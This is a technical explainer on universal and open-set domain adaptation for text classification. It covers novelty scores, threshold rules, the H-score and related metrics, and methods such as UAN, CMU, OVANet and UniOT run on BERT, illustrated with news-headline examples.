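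The second is the cosine similarity to the nearest training example. If v is the vector of the new text and vᵢ the vector of training text i, the score is

s(x) = maxᵢ (v · vᵢ) / (‖v‖ ‖vᵢ‖)

For a new text at (3, 4) and training texts at (4, 3) and (5, 0), the similarities are 0.96 and 0.60, so the score is the higher of the two, 0.96. This method assumes nothing about the shape of a class, but it does assume that texts on the same topic point in similar directions and that one close neighbour is enough to treat a text as familiar. A single odd training example can therefore give an unfamiliar text a high score. For example, if the 2018 sport headlines include one about a stadium that sheltered people after a hurricane, a 2020 headline about a stadium used as a field hospital may look familiar.

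The third is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, with a minus sign so that higher still means more familiar:

s(x) = −minₖ √((v − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (v − μₖ))

This is the distance used in the DDS, except that each class k has its own mean μₖ and covariance matrix Σₖ. The score assumes that each class forms a single bell-shaped cluster. If sport has one cluster of match reports and another of stories about club finances, a new topic that falls between them would be scored as typical of sport.

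The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so the matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. It has no inverse if the class has 768 or fewer training texts. Sharing one matrix among all classes helps, but assumes that the vectors in every class scatter in the same way.

Some models also average the vectors of all the tokens in a text before measuring the distance. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example of how averaging can hide differences between texts. Each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so the distance cannot separate them. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem because they use the vector of a single marker at the start of the text.

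### The 95% rule

A common threshold is the score that 95% of familiar texts exceed. According to Hofmann and colleagues, these texts usually come from a validation set that the model has not seen. With 200 held-out headlines from 2018, the news site's developers would sort the scores and put the threshold just above the tenth lowest.

Kim and colleagues write that they used "the value at the point of 95% from the sorted score values", but they do not say which texts the scores came from. The target test texts are an unlikely source, because a cut at 95% of their scores would flag either 5% or 95% of them, depending on the sort order, and the reported results fit neither. On CLINC-150, the closed-set method AdSPT flagged 98.69% of unknown inputs, which come from three of the seven target topics, so it must have flagged far more than 5% of the target texts. UDALM, another closed-set method,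 labelled 74.92% of the transferable inputs correctly, so it cannot have flagged 95% of the target texts.

Source texts are therefore the more likely choice, but it matters which ones. Classifiers are usually more confident about texts they were trained on, so a threshold set using their scores on those texts tends to be stricter and may reject more than 5% of new source texts.

Even when the threshold is set on held-out texts, the 5% rejection rate applies only to the source. If new wording lowers the scores of sport headlines, the same threshold might reject 30% of those from 2020. The 5% also doesn't indicate how many COVID-19 headlines the model will accept, because none were used to set the threshold.

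Other thresholds depend only on the number of classes. *Universal Domain Adaptation from Foundation Models* (Deng and Jia, 2023) lists several image methods that use entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. These methods flag an input if its entropy exceeds half the maximum. With four sections, that threshold is about 0.69. A headline with probabilities of 61% for politics and 22%, 8% and 8% for the other sections has an entropy of about 1.05, so this rule would flag it even though politics is much more likely than any other section.

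### Why the best threshold needs target labels

Suppose the classifier scores 100 headlines from 2020, and would give every transferable one the right section. The scores fall into three groups:

| Score | Number of headlines | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | Transferable | Transferable |
| 0.6 | 30 | Transferable | Unknown |
| 0.3 | 30 | Unknown | Unknown |

A threshold of 0.5 gives a perfect result in case A but accepts half of the unknown headlines in case B. A threshold of 0.8 is perfect in case B but rejects 30 of the 70 transferable headlines in case A. The developers see the same scores in both cases, so they cannot tell which threshold to use unless someone reads some of the headlines in the middle group.

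Researchers with a labelled test set can try every threshold and report the best result. Kim and colleagues do this for the closed-set methods, and correctly treat the result as an upper bound that a developer could not count on reaching. *OVANet* (Saito and Saenko, 2021) instead learns the boundary of each class from labelled source data and then adapts it to the target domain. This avoids setting a threshold by hand, but the learned boundary can still be in the wrong place for the new domain.

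### The H-score

Once a model has given its answers, Kim and colleagues compute two accuracies. One, a, is the percentage of transferable inputs that get the right class. The other, b, is the percentage of unknown inputs that the model flags. The H-score is their harmonic mean:

H = 2ab / (a + b)

| Accuracy on common classes, a | Accuracy on unknown inputs, b | Ordinary average | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|
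| 80% | 40% | 60 | 53.3 |
| 60% | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| 0% (rejects everything) | 100% | 50 | 0 |

Because the H-score is a harmonic mean, it rises more when the lower of its two accuracies improves. For a model that scores 80% on the common classes and 40% on the unknown inputs, one more point on the unknown inputs raises the H-score by about 0.9, while one more point on the common classes raises it by about 0.2. *Unified Optimal Transport Framework for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2022) credits the measure to CMU, a universal adaptation method from 2020, while *Beyond the Known* (2024) credits it to Bucci and colleagues, also in 2020.

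Papers differ in how they calculate the accuracies in the H-score formula. *Unified Optimal Transport Framework for Universal Domain Adaptation* uses the share of individual items classified correctly, whereas *Towards Adaptive Unknown Authentication for Universal Domain Adaptation by Classifier Paradox* (2022) averages the accuracies of the classes. If a classifier gets 81 of 90 sport headlines and 3 of 10 travel headlines right, its accuracy is 84% by the first method and 60% by the second. If its accuracy on unknown inputs is 60%, its H-score is 70 with the first method and 60 with the second.

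An H-score averaged over several training runs can be lower than the H-score calculated from the average accuracies, but never higher. On the Amazon reviews, AdSPT averaged 30.26% on common classes and 30.93% on unknown inputs over four runs. Those averages give an H-score of 30.6, but Kim and colleagues report 27.12, which is not necessarily an error. Their figure is lower because the runs varied so much, with a standard deviation of about 26 points on unknown inputs.

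### Why plain accuracy rewards the wrong model

Researchers used to compare open-set methods by plain accuracy, the percentage of all target inputs answered correctly. If π is the share of unknown inputs, plain accuracy is (1 − π)a + πb, where a is the accuracy on known inputs and b is the accuracy on unknown inputs. Plain accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on a when π is close to zero and on b when π is close to one. The table compares three invented models on the same headlines.

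| Model | a | b | Accuracy, 2% unknown | Accuracy, 50% unknown | Accuracy, 95% unknown | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 90% | 0% | 88.2% | 45.0% | 4.5% | 0 |
| Does both jobs | 75% | 70% | 74.9% | 72.5% | 70.3% | 72.4 |
| Flags everything | 0% | 100% | 2.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% | 0 |

The second model is the only one useful for universal adaptation, but it ranks first only in the middle accuracy column. *Tightening Classification Boundaries in Open Set Domain Adaptation through Unknown Exploitation* (2023) criticizes accuracy for this reason and notes that nobody knows beforehand which unknown categories will appear, or how many. *Beyond the Known* recommends reporting a and b along with the H-score, as Kim and colleagues do.

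### What the H-score hides

A model with accuracies of 80% and 40% has the same H-score as one with 40% and 80%, although they make very different mistakes. Call them A and B, and suppose that every wrong answer to a transferable headline costs 1. The better choice then depends on the cost of accepting an unknown headline and on how many unknown headlines there are:

| Unknown headlines per 100 | Cost of accepting one | Total cost, model A | Total cost, model B |
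|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 48 | 64 |
| 10 | 20 | 138 | 94 |
| 50 | 5 | 160 | 80 |

Model A does better in the first row and model B in the other two. Misfiling a headline may matter little to a news site, but an assistant that treats an unsupported request as a money transfer can do real harm. Its developers should therefore probably accept more false alarms.

Accuracy on common classes also combines two kinds of error. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (Erlygin and Zaytsev, 2026) separates false rejection, where the system flags a known input, from misidentification, where it accepts the input but assigns the wrong class. The third error is false acceptance of an unknown input. A falsely rejected headline goes to an editor, who can assign the right class, while a misidentified one may go straight onto the wrong page.

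If a model could give reliable probabilities for all the possibilities, decision theory would supply the threshold. Let P₀ be the probability that the input is unknown and Pₖ the probability of the best known class. With costs c for false acceptance (FA), misidentification (ID) and false rejection (FR), the system should accept the input when

c_FA · P₀ + c_ID · (1 − P₀ − Pₖ) < c_FR · (1 − P₀)

A model might give a headline a 20% probability of belonging to no known class (P₀) and a 70% probability of being about sport. If every error has a penalty of 1, the expected penalty is 0.3 for accepting the headline and 0.8 for rejecting it, so the system should label it as sport. If a false acceptance has a penalty of 5 instead, the expected penalty for accepting rises to 1.1, and the system should reject the headline.

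P₀ depends on how common unknown inputs are. If the headline's P₀ is 20% when half of all headlines are unknown, it would be 69% when nine in ten are unknown. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) includes this share in its model as a prior probability, but in universal adaptation nobody knows the share in advance.

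The H-score also describes only one threshold, and it is undefined when the target contains no unknown inputs, because b then has no value.

### Measures across thresholds

AUROC is calculated across all thresholds but does not use the class labels, so a detector can have a perfect AUROC even if the classifier puts every transferable headline in the wrong section.

The false-positive rate at 95% recall, or FPR95, measures a detector's errors at a single threshold. Hofmann and colleagues use it to mean the percentage of unfamiliar texts that the detector accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. Papers that treat unfamiliar texts as the positive class use the same name for the percentage of familiar texts flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones.

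Two detectors can rank differently on AUROC and FPR95. Hofmann and colleagues tested detectors for a model trained to summarise BBC articles, using Reddit posts among the unfamiliar texts. A nearest-neighbour detector on the input vectors had a slightly higher AUROC than a detector based on the entropy of the model's output (94.5% compared with 93.4%). But its FPR95 was 51.3%, compared with 30.5% for the entropy detector. A team that plans to use the 95% rule would be better off with the entropy detector on these texts.

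A curve of correct classification against false acceptance also accounts for the class labels. For each threshold, it plots the share of transferable inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly against the share of unknown inputs that it accepts. Suppose four transferable headlines have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the classifier mislabels the one at 0.8. Two unknown headlines have scores of 0.7 and 0.4.

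| Threshold | Correctly classified | Falsely accepted | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 25% | 0% | 40 |
| 0.65 | 25% | 50% | 33.3 |
| 0.45 | 75% | 50% | 60 |
| 0 | 75% | 100% | 0 |

Each H-score comes from a single point on the curve. The area under the curve is the probability that the model labels a random transferable input correctly and also scores it higher than a random unknown one. That is true of four of the eight pairs here, so the area is 50%, while the AUROC is 75%. The difference comes entirely from the misclassified headline. The curve is the most informative of these measures for universal adaptation, but a developer still has to pick one point on it. The area also includes thresholds that nobody would use.

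A method that ranks inputs well can still score badly if its threshold is poorly chosen. Deng and Jia proposed the universal classification rate (UCR), a measure designed to be insensitive to the threshold and the ratio of known to unknown inputs. On VisDA, an image dataset, they compared a model trained only on the source domain with DANCE, the method from *Universal Domain Adaptation through Self Supervision*. Both used negative entropy as the score and the same fixed threshold. With a ResNet-50 backbone, DANCE had a lower H-score than the source-only model (2.8 against 30.3) but a higher UCR (44.1 against 24.6). Most of DANCE's low H-score is probably due to the threshold rather than the ranking.

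### Scoring the reliability of each decision

In recent work on open-set text classification, Erlygin and Zaytsev also study which of a system's answers a person should check. They start with a fixed system that compares each text's vector with one typical vector per class and accepts the text if the cosine similarity is high enough. They set the threshold to allow a chosen rate of false acceptance, from 10% to 50%. They then rank all the decisions, including rejections, by an uncertainty score and remove the most uncertain ones first to see how fast the results on the rest improve.

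They summarise this with the Prediction Rejection Ratio (PRR):

PRR = (area for the score − area for random removal) / (area for perfect removal − area for random removal)

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is calculated from areas under curves of the F1 score against the share of decisions removed. One curve removes decisions in the model's order, one in random order, and one in an ideal order that removes all errors first. The PRR is the model's gain in area over random order divided by the ideal order's gain. If the three areas are 0.92, 0.80 and 0.95, the PRR is 0.12 / 0.15 = 0.8. A PRR of 1 means that the model's order removes all errors first, 0 means that it is no better than chance, and a negative value means that it is worse than chance. The table gives results at a false-acceptance rate of 10%.

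| Uncertainty score | Yahoo Answers | AGNews | DBPedia | PAN (authors) | CLINC-150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the threshold | −0.18 | −0.02 | 0.36 | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| Quality of the text's vector (SCF) | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Both kinds of uncertainty (HolUE) | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.73 |

On three of the five datasets, using distance from the threshold to measure confidence worked worse than removing decisions at random. This is probably because a strict threshold rejects many known texts, some of which score far below it and so count as confident rejections. HolUE, which also takes into account whether a text lies between classes, did much better on these datasets. On AGNews at a false-acceptance rate of 20%, however, it did slightly worse than distance from the threshold, scoring 0.41 against 0.42.

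HolUE's training also used labels that are unavailable in universal adaptation. Erlygin and Zaytsev trained its final step on a validation set with labelled errors, including errors on unknown texts. For CLINC-150, the unknown texts were real out-of-scope requests, which Kim and colleagues' benchmark leaves out.

In a follow-up paper from September 2026, Erlygin and colleagues explain why HolUE needs this step. Its components measure how far the probabilities have moved from their starting values, which is closely related to entropy and can rank decisions wrongly. Suppose that, with five possible answers, one headline has probabilities of 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% and 0%, and another has 60% for one answer and 10% for each of the others. The first has lower entropy, about 0.69 against 1.23, so it looks more certain, but its most likely answer is wrong 50% of the time, compared with 40% for the second.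 On Yahoo Answers, when one decision was wrong and the other correct, the untrained measure ranked the pair in the wrong order 81% of the time.

Their alternative, MPRisk, estimates the probability that the system's decision is wrong. For an accepted text, this is the probability that the text is unknown or belongs to another class, and for a rejected text, the probability that it belongs to a known class. MPRisk also adds a penalty for rejected texts with a poor-quality vector, since a garbled text from a known class can get a high probability of being unknown. It needs only four weights, but the researchers choose them for the best PRR on validation data, so they don't reflect how serious each mistake is in any particular application.

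### What to look for in published results

A reader comparing methods on such a benchmark should look for the following:

1. Both accuracies beside every H-score, with a statement of whether they average over texts or over classes. Common-class errors should appear separately as false rejections and misidentifications.

2. The exact scoring function, including whether a distance runs to a training example, a class or the whole source.

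3. The threshold rule and the data behind it: training texts, held-out source texts or target texts. A threshold tuned on target labels belongs in a separate column marked as an upper bound.

4. The number of unknown and transferable inputs in the test set, and the false-alarm rate on a target with no unknown inputs.

5. A curve of correct classification against false acceptance, or at least its area. If the paper gives FPR95, it should say which group counts as positive.

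6. Total costs for a few plausible prices of each error and shares of unknown inputs. A method that wins under all of them is a safer choice than one that wins only on the H-score.

7. The spread over training runs for each accuracy as well as for the H-score, since a stable average can hide a threshold that accepts nearly everything in one run and rejects nearly everything in the next.

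## Image methods for universal adaptation and how they run on text

A closed-set method can handle new classes only if someone adds a scoring function and a threshold after training. The image methods UAN, CMU, OVANet and UniOT have their own rules for rejecting unknown inputs. Kim and colleagues ran all four on text, along with the closed-set methods DANN, UDALM and AdSPT. UAN and CMU build on DANN, the oldest of the seven methods.

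### DANN: making two domains look alike

Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues described the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) in 2016. It adds a domain discriminator to an ordinary classifier. The encoder turns a text into a vector v, the classifier predicts its section, and the discriminator outputs D(v), the probability that the text comes from the source. The discriminator's loss is

L_D = −(mean of log D(v) over source texts) − (mean of log(1 − D(v)) over target texts)

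Training adjusts the discriminator to lower L_D. At the same time, it adjusts the encoder to lower

L_class − λ L_D

where L_class is the classification loss on the labelled source texts and λ controls the strength of the alignment. Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss falls when the discriminator gets worse. If the discriminator gives headlines from 2018 a probability of 0.9 and headlines from 2020 a probability of 0.1, L_D is about 0.21. If it cannot tell the two years apart and gives every headline 0.5, L_D rises to about 1.39, which is what the encoder's training aims for.

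Every target headline has the same weight in this loss, so DANN also aligns headlines about COVID-19 with the old sections. UAN and CMU are designed to prevent this by giving such headlines less weight.

### UAN: weighting headlines by similarity and uncertainty

The Universal Adaptation Network (UAN) of You and colleagues estimates how transferable each item is and uses the estimate for both alignment and rejection. It has two discriminators. One takes part in the adversarial training, as in DANN. The other only learns to tell source from target, and its output d(x) measures how much an item looks like the source. The weight of a target item is

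w_t(x) = d(x) − H(x) / log |Cₛ|

H(x) is the entropy of the class probabilities, and dividing it by its maximum, log |Cₛ|, gives a number between 0 and 1. A target headline therefore gets a high weight if it looks like a source headline and the classifier predicts its section with high confidence.

Source items get the opposite weight, w_s(x) = H(x) / log |Cₛ| − d(x), which favours source headlines that the classifier is less sure about. The reasoning is that target headlines about sport affect how the encoder represents source headlines about sport, so the classifier becomes a little less certain about them and they look a little more like the target. If the site has closed its wedding section, nothing in the target resembles the source headlines about weddings, so the classifier stays certain about them and they remain easy to recognise as source.

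UAN trains in three steps, which it repeats for each batch:

1. Train the classifier on labelled source items and the second discriminator to tell the domains apart.
2. Compute w_s and w_t for the items in the batch and rescale them.
3. Train the first discriminator and the encoder against each other as in DANN, with each item's term in L_D multiplied by its weight.

The trained model labels an input x as unknown if w_t(x) is below a fixed threshold w₀ and otherwise assigns it the most probable source class.

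The similarity term can work against adaptation. Suppose the classifier gives the empty-stadium headline a 90% probability of being sport and divides the rest equally among the other three sections, for a normalised entropy of 0.31. If the new wording makes the headline look unlike the source, with d = 0.2, its weight is 0.2 − 0.31 = −0.11. A headline about quarantined cruise passengers has probabilities of 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%, for a normalised entropy of 0.76. But it uses old travel vocabulary, so d might be 0.7 and its weight 0.7 − 0.76 = −0.06. The unknown headline then has the higher weight, so any threshold that flags it also flags the transferable sport headline.

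### CMU: combining three measures of uncertainty

In 2020, Fu, Cao and colleagues criticised both halves of UAN's weight in *Learning to Detect Open Classes for Universal Domain Adaptation*. They found that the discriminator's predictions were mostly overconfident, and that entropy separates some predictions badly when there are many classes. A prediction that is certain of one class and a prediction split evenly between two classes differ in entropy by log 2. This difference is half of the possible range with four classes, but only 13% with the 200 source classes in one of their image experiments.

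Their method, Calibrated Multiple Uncertainties (CMU), drops the similarity term and uses several classifiers on top of one encoder. The classifiers start from different random values and receive the training data in different orders. On images, they also receive differently altered copies of the data. Their errors don't change the encoder, which helps keep them from becoming alike. CMU computes three quantities for each target item:

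- entropy, averaged over the classifiers
- confidence, which is the largest class probability, also averaged over the classifiers
- disagreement, which measures how far the classifiers' predictions spread around their mean (the paper calls this "consistency", although a high value means that they disagree)

After rescaling entropy e and disagreement s to lie between 0 and 1, and with c for confidence, the weight is

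w_t = [(1 − e) + (1 − s) + c] / 3

Disagreement between classifiers is useful when individual classifiers are confidently wrong. If one classifier is 90% sure that a field-hospital headline is about sport and another is 90% sure that it is about travel, both have high confidence and low entropy, so only their disagreement suggests that the headline may be unknown.

CMU then estimates which source classes also occur in the target. It takes the target items with weights above the threshold w₀, averages their class probabilities, and gives each source item the average for its class as a weight. If almost no 2020 headline above the threshold looks like a wedding story, the source headlines about weddings get a weight near zero. CMU then aligns the source and target as DANN does, but with these weights. At test time, it flags an input if w_t is at or below w₀.

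For a headline with an entropy of 0.76, a disagreement of 0.40 and a confidence of 0.61, the weight is 0.48. CMU would accept the headline at a threshold of 0.45 and flag it at 0.50. Fu and colleagues report that the H-score changed little between thresholds of 0.45 and 0.60, but they show this for only one pair of image domains. They describe the threshold, w₀, as validated, but in *OVANet*, Saito and Saenko suspect that the validation used labelled target data, which a developer would not have.

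The three measures can conflict. Fu and colleagues regard a prediction of 50%, 50% and 0% as more uncertain than one of 50%, 25% and 25%. Both have the same confidence, but the first has lower entropy (0.69 versus 1.04), so the entropy term makes it look more familiar.

Entropy still contributed the most of the three in tests on Office-31, a set of photographs of office objects. Removing it lowered the average H-score from 73.1 to 69.8, while removing confidence or disagreement lowered the score by less than one point. Computing entropy and confidence from a single classifier lowered the score to 69.5. Adding UAN's domain similarity to the full method changed the score by only 0.01, which supports leaving it out, at least for these images.

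### OVANet: learning a boundary for each class

Saito and Saenko wanted to avoid choosing a threshold, so they use the distance between neighbouring source classes to estimate how far a class extends. If a classifier has learned where sport ends and politics begins, a headline well outside that boundary is probably not about sport.

OVANet has an ordinary classifier, which picks the most likely class, and a separate yes-or-no classifier for each source class. The sport classifier outputs a probability qₛₚₒᵣₜ that a headline is about sport, and its other output is the probability that it isn't. The probabilities from different yes-or-no classifiers don't have to add up to one, so a headline can get a "no" from all of them. For a source text x with label y, their loss is

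L_ova = −log q_y(x) − log(1 − q_h(x))

where h is the wrong class with the highest probability. Saito and Saenko call this hard negative sampling.

Suppose a source headline about a football transfer gets these probabilities:

| Yes-or-no classifier | Probability of "yes" | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sport (the correct label) | 0.80 | Raise the probability |
| Politics | 0.30 | Lower the probability |
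| Travel | 0.10 | None |
| Weddings | 0.05 | None |

The loss is −log 0.80 − log 0.70, or about 0.58. It leaves out travel and weddings because their classifiers easily reject the headline. If training used every wrong class each time, the many easy examples could leave the boundary of politics too wide. Saito and Saenko give the example of a cat classifier that learns mostly from turtles and therefore accepts dogs.

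The unlabelled target texts enter through a second loss, the sum of the entropies of all the yes-or-no classifiers:

L_ent = −Σₖ [qₖ log qₖ + (1 − qₖ) log(1 − qₖ)]

Lowering this loss pushes each probability away from 0.5, towards 0 or 1. The full training loss is the ordinary classification loss plus L_ova on source texts plus λ L_ent on target texts, with λ = 0.1. In use, the ordinary classifier picks a class, and OVANet accepts it if that class's yes-or-no classifier outputs more than 0.5.

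| Headline from 2020 | Ordinary classifier, sport | Sport's yes-or-no classifier | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match in an empty stadium | 60% | 0.55 | Sport |
| Stadium becomes a field hospital | 70% | 0.20 | Unknown |

A threshold on the ordinary classifier's probability could not get both headlines right, because the unknown one has the higher probability. OVANet can, and its entropy loss would then push the empty-stadium headline's score from 0.55 towards 1 and the unknown headline's score from 0.20 towards 0. The loss can also reinforce mistakes. If the empty-stadium headline had started at 0.45, training would have pushed its score towards 0 and made the model more certain that the headline is unknown.

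Hard negative sampling matters most with many classes. Removing it lowered accuracy on unknown inputs from 74.4% to 11.3% on an image task with 200 source classes, but only from 90.3% to 82.7% on one with ten. OVANet's main strength is where it puts the boundary between known and unknown inputs, since it ranks inputs only slightly better than simpler scores do. Before adaptation to the target, its AUROC on the 200-class task was 67.3%, compared with 66.8% for entropy and 65.5% for the maximum softmax probability.

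Having few source classes could be a problem for OVANet on text. Saito and Saenko found that OVANet rejected unknown images at least as well when it had more known classes, because it had more near neighbours to learn from. The sources in Kim and colleagues' benchmark have only 7 to 21 classes. If the classes closest to sport are politics and weddings, the boundary around sport may be wide enough to include headlines about field hospitals. This could explain why OVANet accepted most of the unknown texts in all eight settings.

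### UniOT: matching headlines to classes under a budget

UAN, CMU and OVANet evaluate each target item mostly on its own. *Unified Optimal Transport Framework for Universal Domain Adaptation*, by Chang and colleagues, introduces UniOT, which matches a whole group of target items to the source classes at once. It uses optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, such as sending goods from factories to shops at the lowest total cost. In UniOT, the target headlines correspond to the factories and the source classes to the shops, with similarity used in place of cost.

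Each source class has a prototype, a vector that stands for the class. Let Sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between headline i and the prototype of class j, and let Qᵢⱼ be the amount that headline i sends to class j. In ordinary optimal transport, each of B headlines sends exactly 1/B and each class receives exactly its set share, so even a headline about COVID-19 must send its full amount to old sections. UniOT instead uses unbalanced optimal transport, which only penalises departures from these amounts. It maximises

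Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼ Sᵢⱼ + ε H(Q) − κ [KL(r ‖ a) + KL(c ‖ b)]

The amounts that the headlines send are in r, and the amounts that the classes receive are in c. The intended amounts are in a and b. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. H(Q) is the entropy of the whole matching, and including it with a small weight, ε = 0.01, makes the solution less abrupt and easier to compute. The penalty has a weight of κ = 0.5.

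A small case has two source classes, politics and sport, and four headlines, each similar to only one class. With the default settings and this symmetrical arrangement, the amount sent by a headline is proportional to exp(S/0.51), because κ + ε = 0.51. After rescaling so that the amounts add up to 100%, the result is as follows:

| Headline from 2020 | Nearest class | Similarity | Share of the total |
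|---|---|---|---|
| Votes counted overnight | Politics | 0.8 | 38% |
| Match in an empty stadium | Sport | 0.8 | 38% |
| New infection figures | Politics | 0.2 | 12% |
| Stadium becomes a field hospital | Sport | 0.2 | 12% |

UniOT uses the average share, 1/B, as its cut-off. Here that is 25%, so it accepts the first two headlines and treats the other two as unknown. During training, a headline must also belong to a class that receives at least the average amount, 1/|Cₛ|. Politics and sport each receive 50%, so they just meet this condition. If the source also had a weddings section and few headlines matched it, the condition would exclude those headlines. UniOT then trains on the accepted headlines, using their nearest classes as labels. It also gradually adjusts the intended amounts b towards what each class has been receiving, so a class that is missing from the target is no longer assigned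 an equal share.

Comparing headlines with the average fails when nearly all of them are transferable. Suppose two politics headlines have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, and two sport headlines have the same values. Their shares are 27% and 23% in each section, so UniOT would reject the two headlines with 23%, even though they are transferable.

UniOT's remedy is called adaptive filling. It counts headlines with a similarity above 0.7 as positive and the rest as negative, then adds artificial or reused examples to the smaller group until the two are the same size. An artificial negative is the average of a headline's vector and the prototype least similar to it. If those two vectors have a similarity of zero, the average has a similarity of 0.5 with that prototype.

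In the example, UniOT adds four such negatives, which makes eight items and lowers the cut-off to 12.5%. The headlines with a similarity of 0.9 have shares of about 18% each, those with 0.8 have 15%, and the negatives have 8%, so all four real headlines pass. In tests on Office-Home, a larger image collection that also includes artistic images and clip art, removing adaptive filling lowered the average H-score from 76.6 to 72.7.

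UniOT also groups the target items among themselves. It creates K new prototypes and matches target items to them by ordinary optimal transport. Every prototype must receive the same total weight, which stops all the items from collapsing into one group. Training then pulls each item towards its assigned prototypes, and trains each item and its nearest neighbour to match each other's assignments. With enough headlines, one group might contain infection figures and another lockdown rules. UniOT still labels both "unknown", but an editor could use the groups to name new sections.

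The full loss is

L = L_class + λ (L_match + L_group)

with λ = 0.1. L_match is the loss on the accepted target items and L_group the loss from grouping. In tests on Office, dropping L_match lowered the average H-score from 91.1 to 79.7, and dropping L_group lowered it to 83.6. On Office-Home, dropping L_match cost only about one point and dropping L_group nearly seven, so the value of each part depends on the data.

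At inference, UniOT solves the matching problem again for all target items together, so its answer for one headline can depend on the others. In a group of four, before any filling, a politics headline with a similarity of 0.5 passes if the other politics headline has 0.2 and fails if the other has 0.9. This could be acceptable for a news site that sorts its archive overnight, but an assistant that answers one request at a time would need to compare each request with a stored collection. If Kim and colleagues kept this step, UniOT could use the whole test set before giving any answer, unlike a method with a threshold fixed on source data.

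### UDALM and AdSPT: adaptation through language modelling

The other two closed-set methods come from research on text and use the task on which BERT was pretrained, predicting hidden words. Constantinos Karouzos and colleagues introduced UDALM in 2021. It has two stages:

1. Continue BERT's pretraining on the unlabelled target texts by hiding some of their words and training the model to predict them.
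2. Train on both domains together, with a classification loss on labelled source texts and the hidden-word loss on target texts.

The loss in the second stage is a weighted sum:

L = α L_class(source) + (1 − α) L_words(target)

From 2020 headlines such as "the match took place behind closed [hidden word]", the model might learn how sports reporters now write. Keeping the hidden-word task in the second stage makes the model less likely to forget this while it learns the sections.

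UDALM has no discriminator, so nothing in its loss explicitly forces the two domains to overlap. It also learns the vocabulary of COVID-19 headlines without having to assign them to old sections. It is therefore less likely than DANN to pull new classes into old ones. But its loss does not train it to recognize those headlines as unknown, so rejecting them still depends on a threshold added afterwards.

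Hui Wu and Xiaodong Shi proposed AdSPT in 2022 for sentiment analysis across domains. It turns classification into filling in a blank. For a film review, the model might predict whether "good" or "bad" fits the blank, and that word gives the label. The words around the blank form a prompt. A soft prompt replaces ordinary prompt words with trainable vectors, and AdSPT learns separate soft prompts for different domains. It also trains the model against a domain discriminator, as in DANN, so that the vector for the blank contains as little information as possible about the domain.

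For news, the words in the blank could be section names. Their meanings would give the model some information before it has read any labelled headline. But a closed-set method allows only the old names, so for a headline about infections it would still have to fill the blank with "travel" or another old name.

| Method | Use of unlabelled target texts | When it flags an input |
|---|---|---|
| DANN | Aligns all of them with the source | Score below an added threshold |
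| UDALM | Learns to predict their hidden words | Score below an added threshold |
| AdSPT | Aligns their blanks with the source, using soft prompts | Score below an added threshold |
| UAN | Aligns them according to similarity and certainty | Weight below a fixed threshold |
| CMU | Aligns them according to three uncertainty measures | Weight at or below a fixed threshold |
| OVANet | Pushes yes-or-no answers away from 0.5 | The chosen class's classifier answers "no" |
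| UniOT | Matches them to source classes and groups them | Share below the average |

### Replacing the image network with BERT

The image methods need only small changes to run on text because their losses work on vectors and class scores. The original experiments with CMU, OVANet and UniOT mainly used ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet. Kim and colleagues replaced this network with the 12-layer BERT-base and gave every method BERT's output vector for [CLS], the token that marks the start of each text. The discriminators, yes-or-no classifiers and transport problem can then work on this vector as they did on image vectors.

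They trained each model for up to ten epochs (passes through the training data) in batches of 32 texts. They used accuracy on source texts to choose when to stop training and to set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The chosen learning rates range from 0.000005 to 0.0005, a factor of 100.

Source accuracy is a weak guide to how well a model adapts to a new domain and rejects what it cannot handle. Two learning rates might give accuracies of 91% and 92% on headlines from 2012 but very different rejection rates on headlines from 2017. Stopping early can also end training before the losses on target texts have had much effect, because a classifier may reach its best source accuracy within a few epochs. If an adaptation method fails under these rules, its settings may be the cause.

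Differences between the backbones may also matter. ResNet-50 was pretrained to distinguish a thousand kinds of object, but BERT's pretraining involved no such categories, so BERT has to learn from the source labels which differences between texts matter. The image version of CMU also gives each classifier differently altered copies of the same photographs. Cropping or mirroring a photograph leaves its subject unchanged, but there is no equally safe way to alter a headline. UniOT may be easier to move to text in this respect because its grouping step compares an item with its nearest neighbour instead of with an altered copy.

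AdSPT, as Wu and Shi designed it, classifies a text from the vector for the blank. Kim and colleagues write that they used the start marker's vector for all methods, but they don't explain how this fits with AdSPT's design, so their version may differ from the original.

### Why a threshold from images may fail on text

According to Kim and colleagues, UAN and CMU kept the fixed thresholds defined for images. A suitable threshold depends on the scores a model produces, which can change with the backbone, the number of classes and the domains.

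UAN shows how this can go wrong. It gives each input a weight, which is the input's similarity to the source minus its normalised entropy. Suppose UAN flags inputs whose weight is below −0.5. An image network that spreads its probabilities widely might give an unknown photograph a similarity of 0.1 and a normalised entropy of 0.8. The weight is then −0.7, so UAN flags the photograph.

Suppose BERT has learned the seven source sections of the *HuffPost* settings and assigns an unknown headline a 95% probability of belonging to one of them, with the rest divided equally among the other six. The normalised entropy is about 0.15. Since similarity cannot be negative, the weight cannot fall below −0.15, and UAN will accept the headline whatever the discriminator's output. If BERT is this confident about most headlines, UAN will almost never flag anything. Kim and colleagues found that UAN flagged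 no unknown inputs in any setting. They attribute this to the threshold but don't report its value or the distribution of the weights.

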